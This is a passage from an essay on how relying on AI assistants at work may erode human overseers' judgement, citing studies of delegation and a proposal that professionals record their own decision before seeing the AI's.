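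Records of people directing AI at work are more relevant. Anthropic let Stanford researchers study about 250,000 conversations through its privacy tool. They found that over half involved delegating consequential tasks, but people still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. That division might suit a programmer. But for the manager, fairness can depend on details such as who works at Christmas, and if she never decides them, she may stop thinking about fairness.

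Overseers could also be more or less vulnerable than consumers. Their training, colleagues and professional duties give them reasons to keep checking. But their employer usually chooses the assistant, so an overseer who dislikes its effect on her can't just stop using it. The colonoscopists' expertise did not clearly protect their unaided performance.

An employer can also collect evidence that a chatbot company can't. Margondai and colleagues recommend that professionals commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In experiments they cite, such designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice, though people found them more effort and liked them less. If the manager had to say who should work at Christmas before she saw the assistant's draft, she would keep practising making such decisions, and the hospital would have a dated record of what she cared about beforehand.
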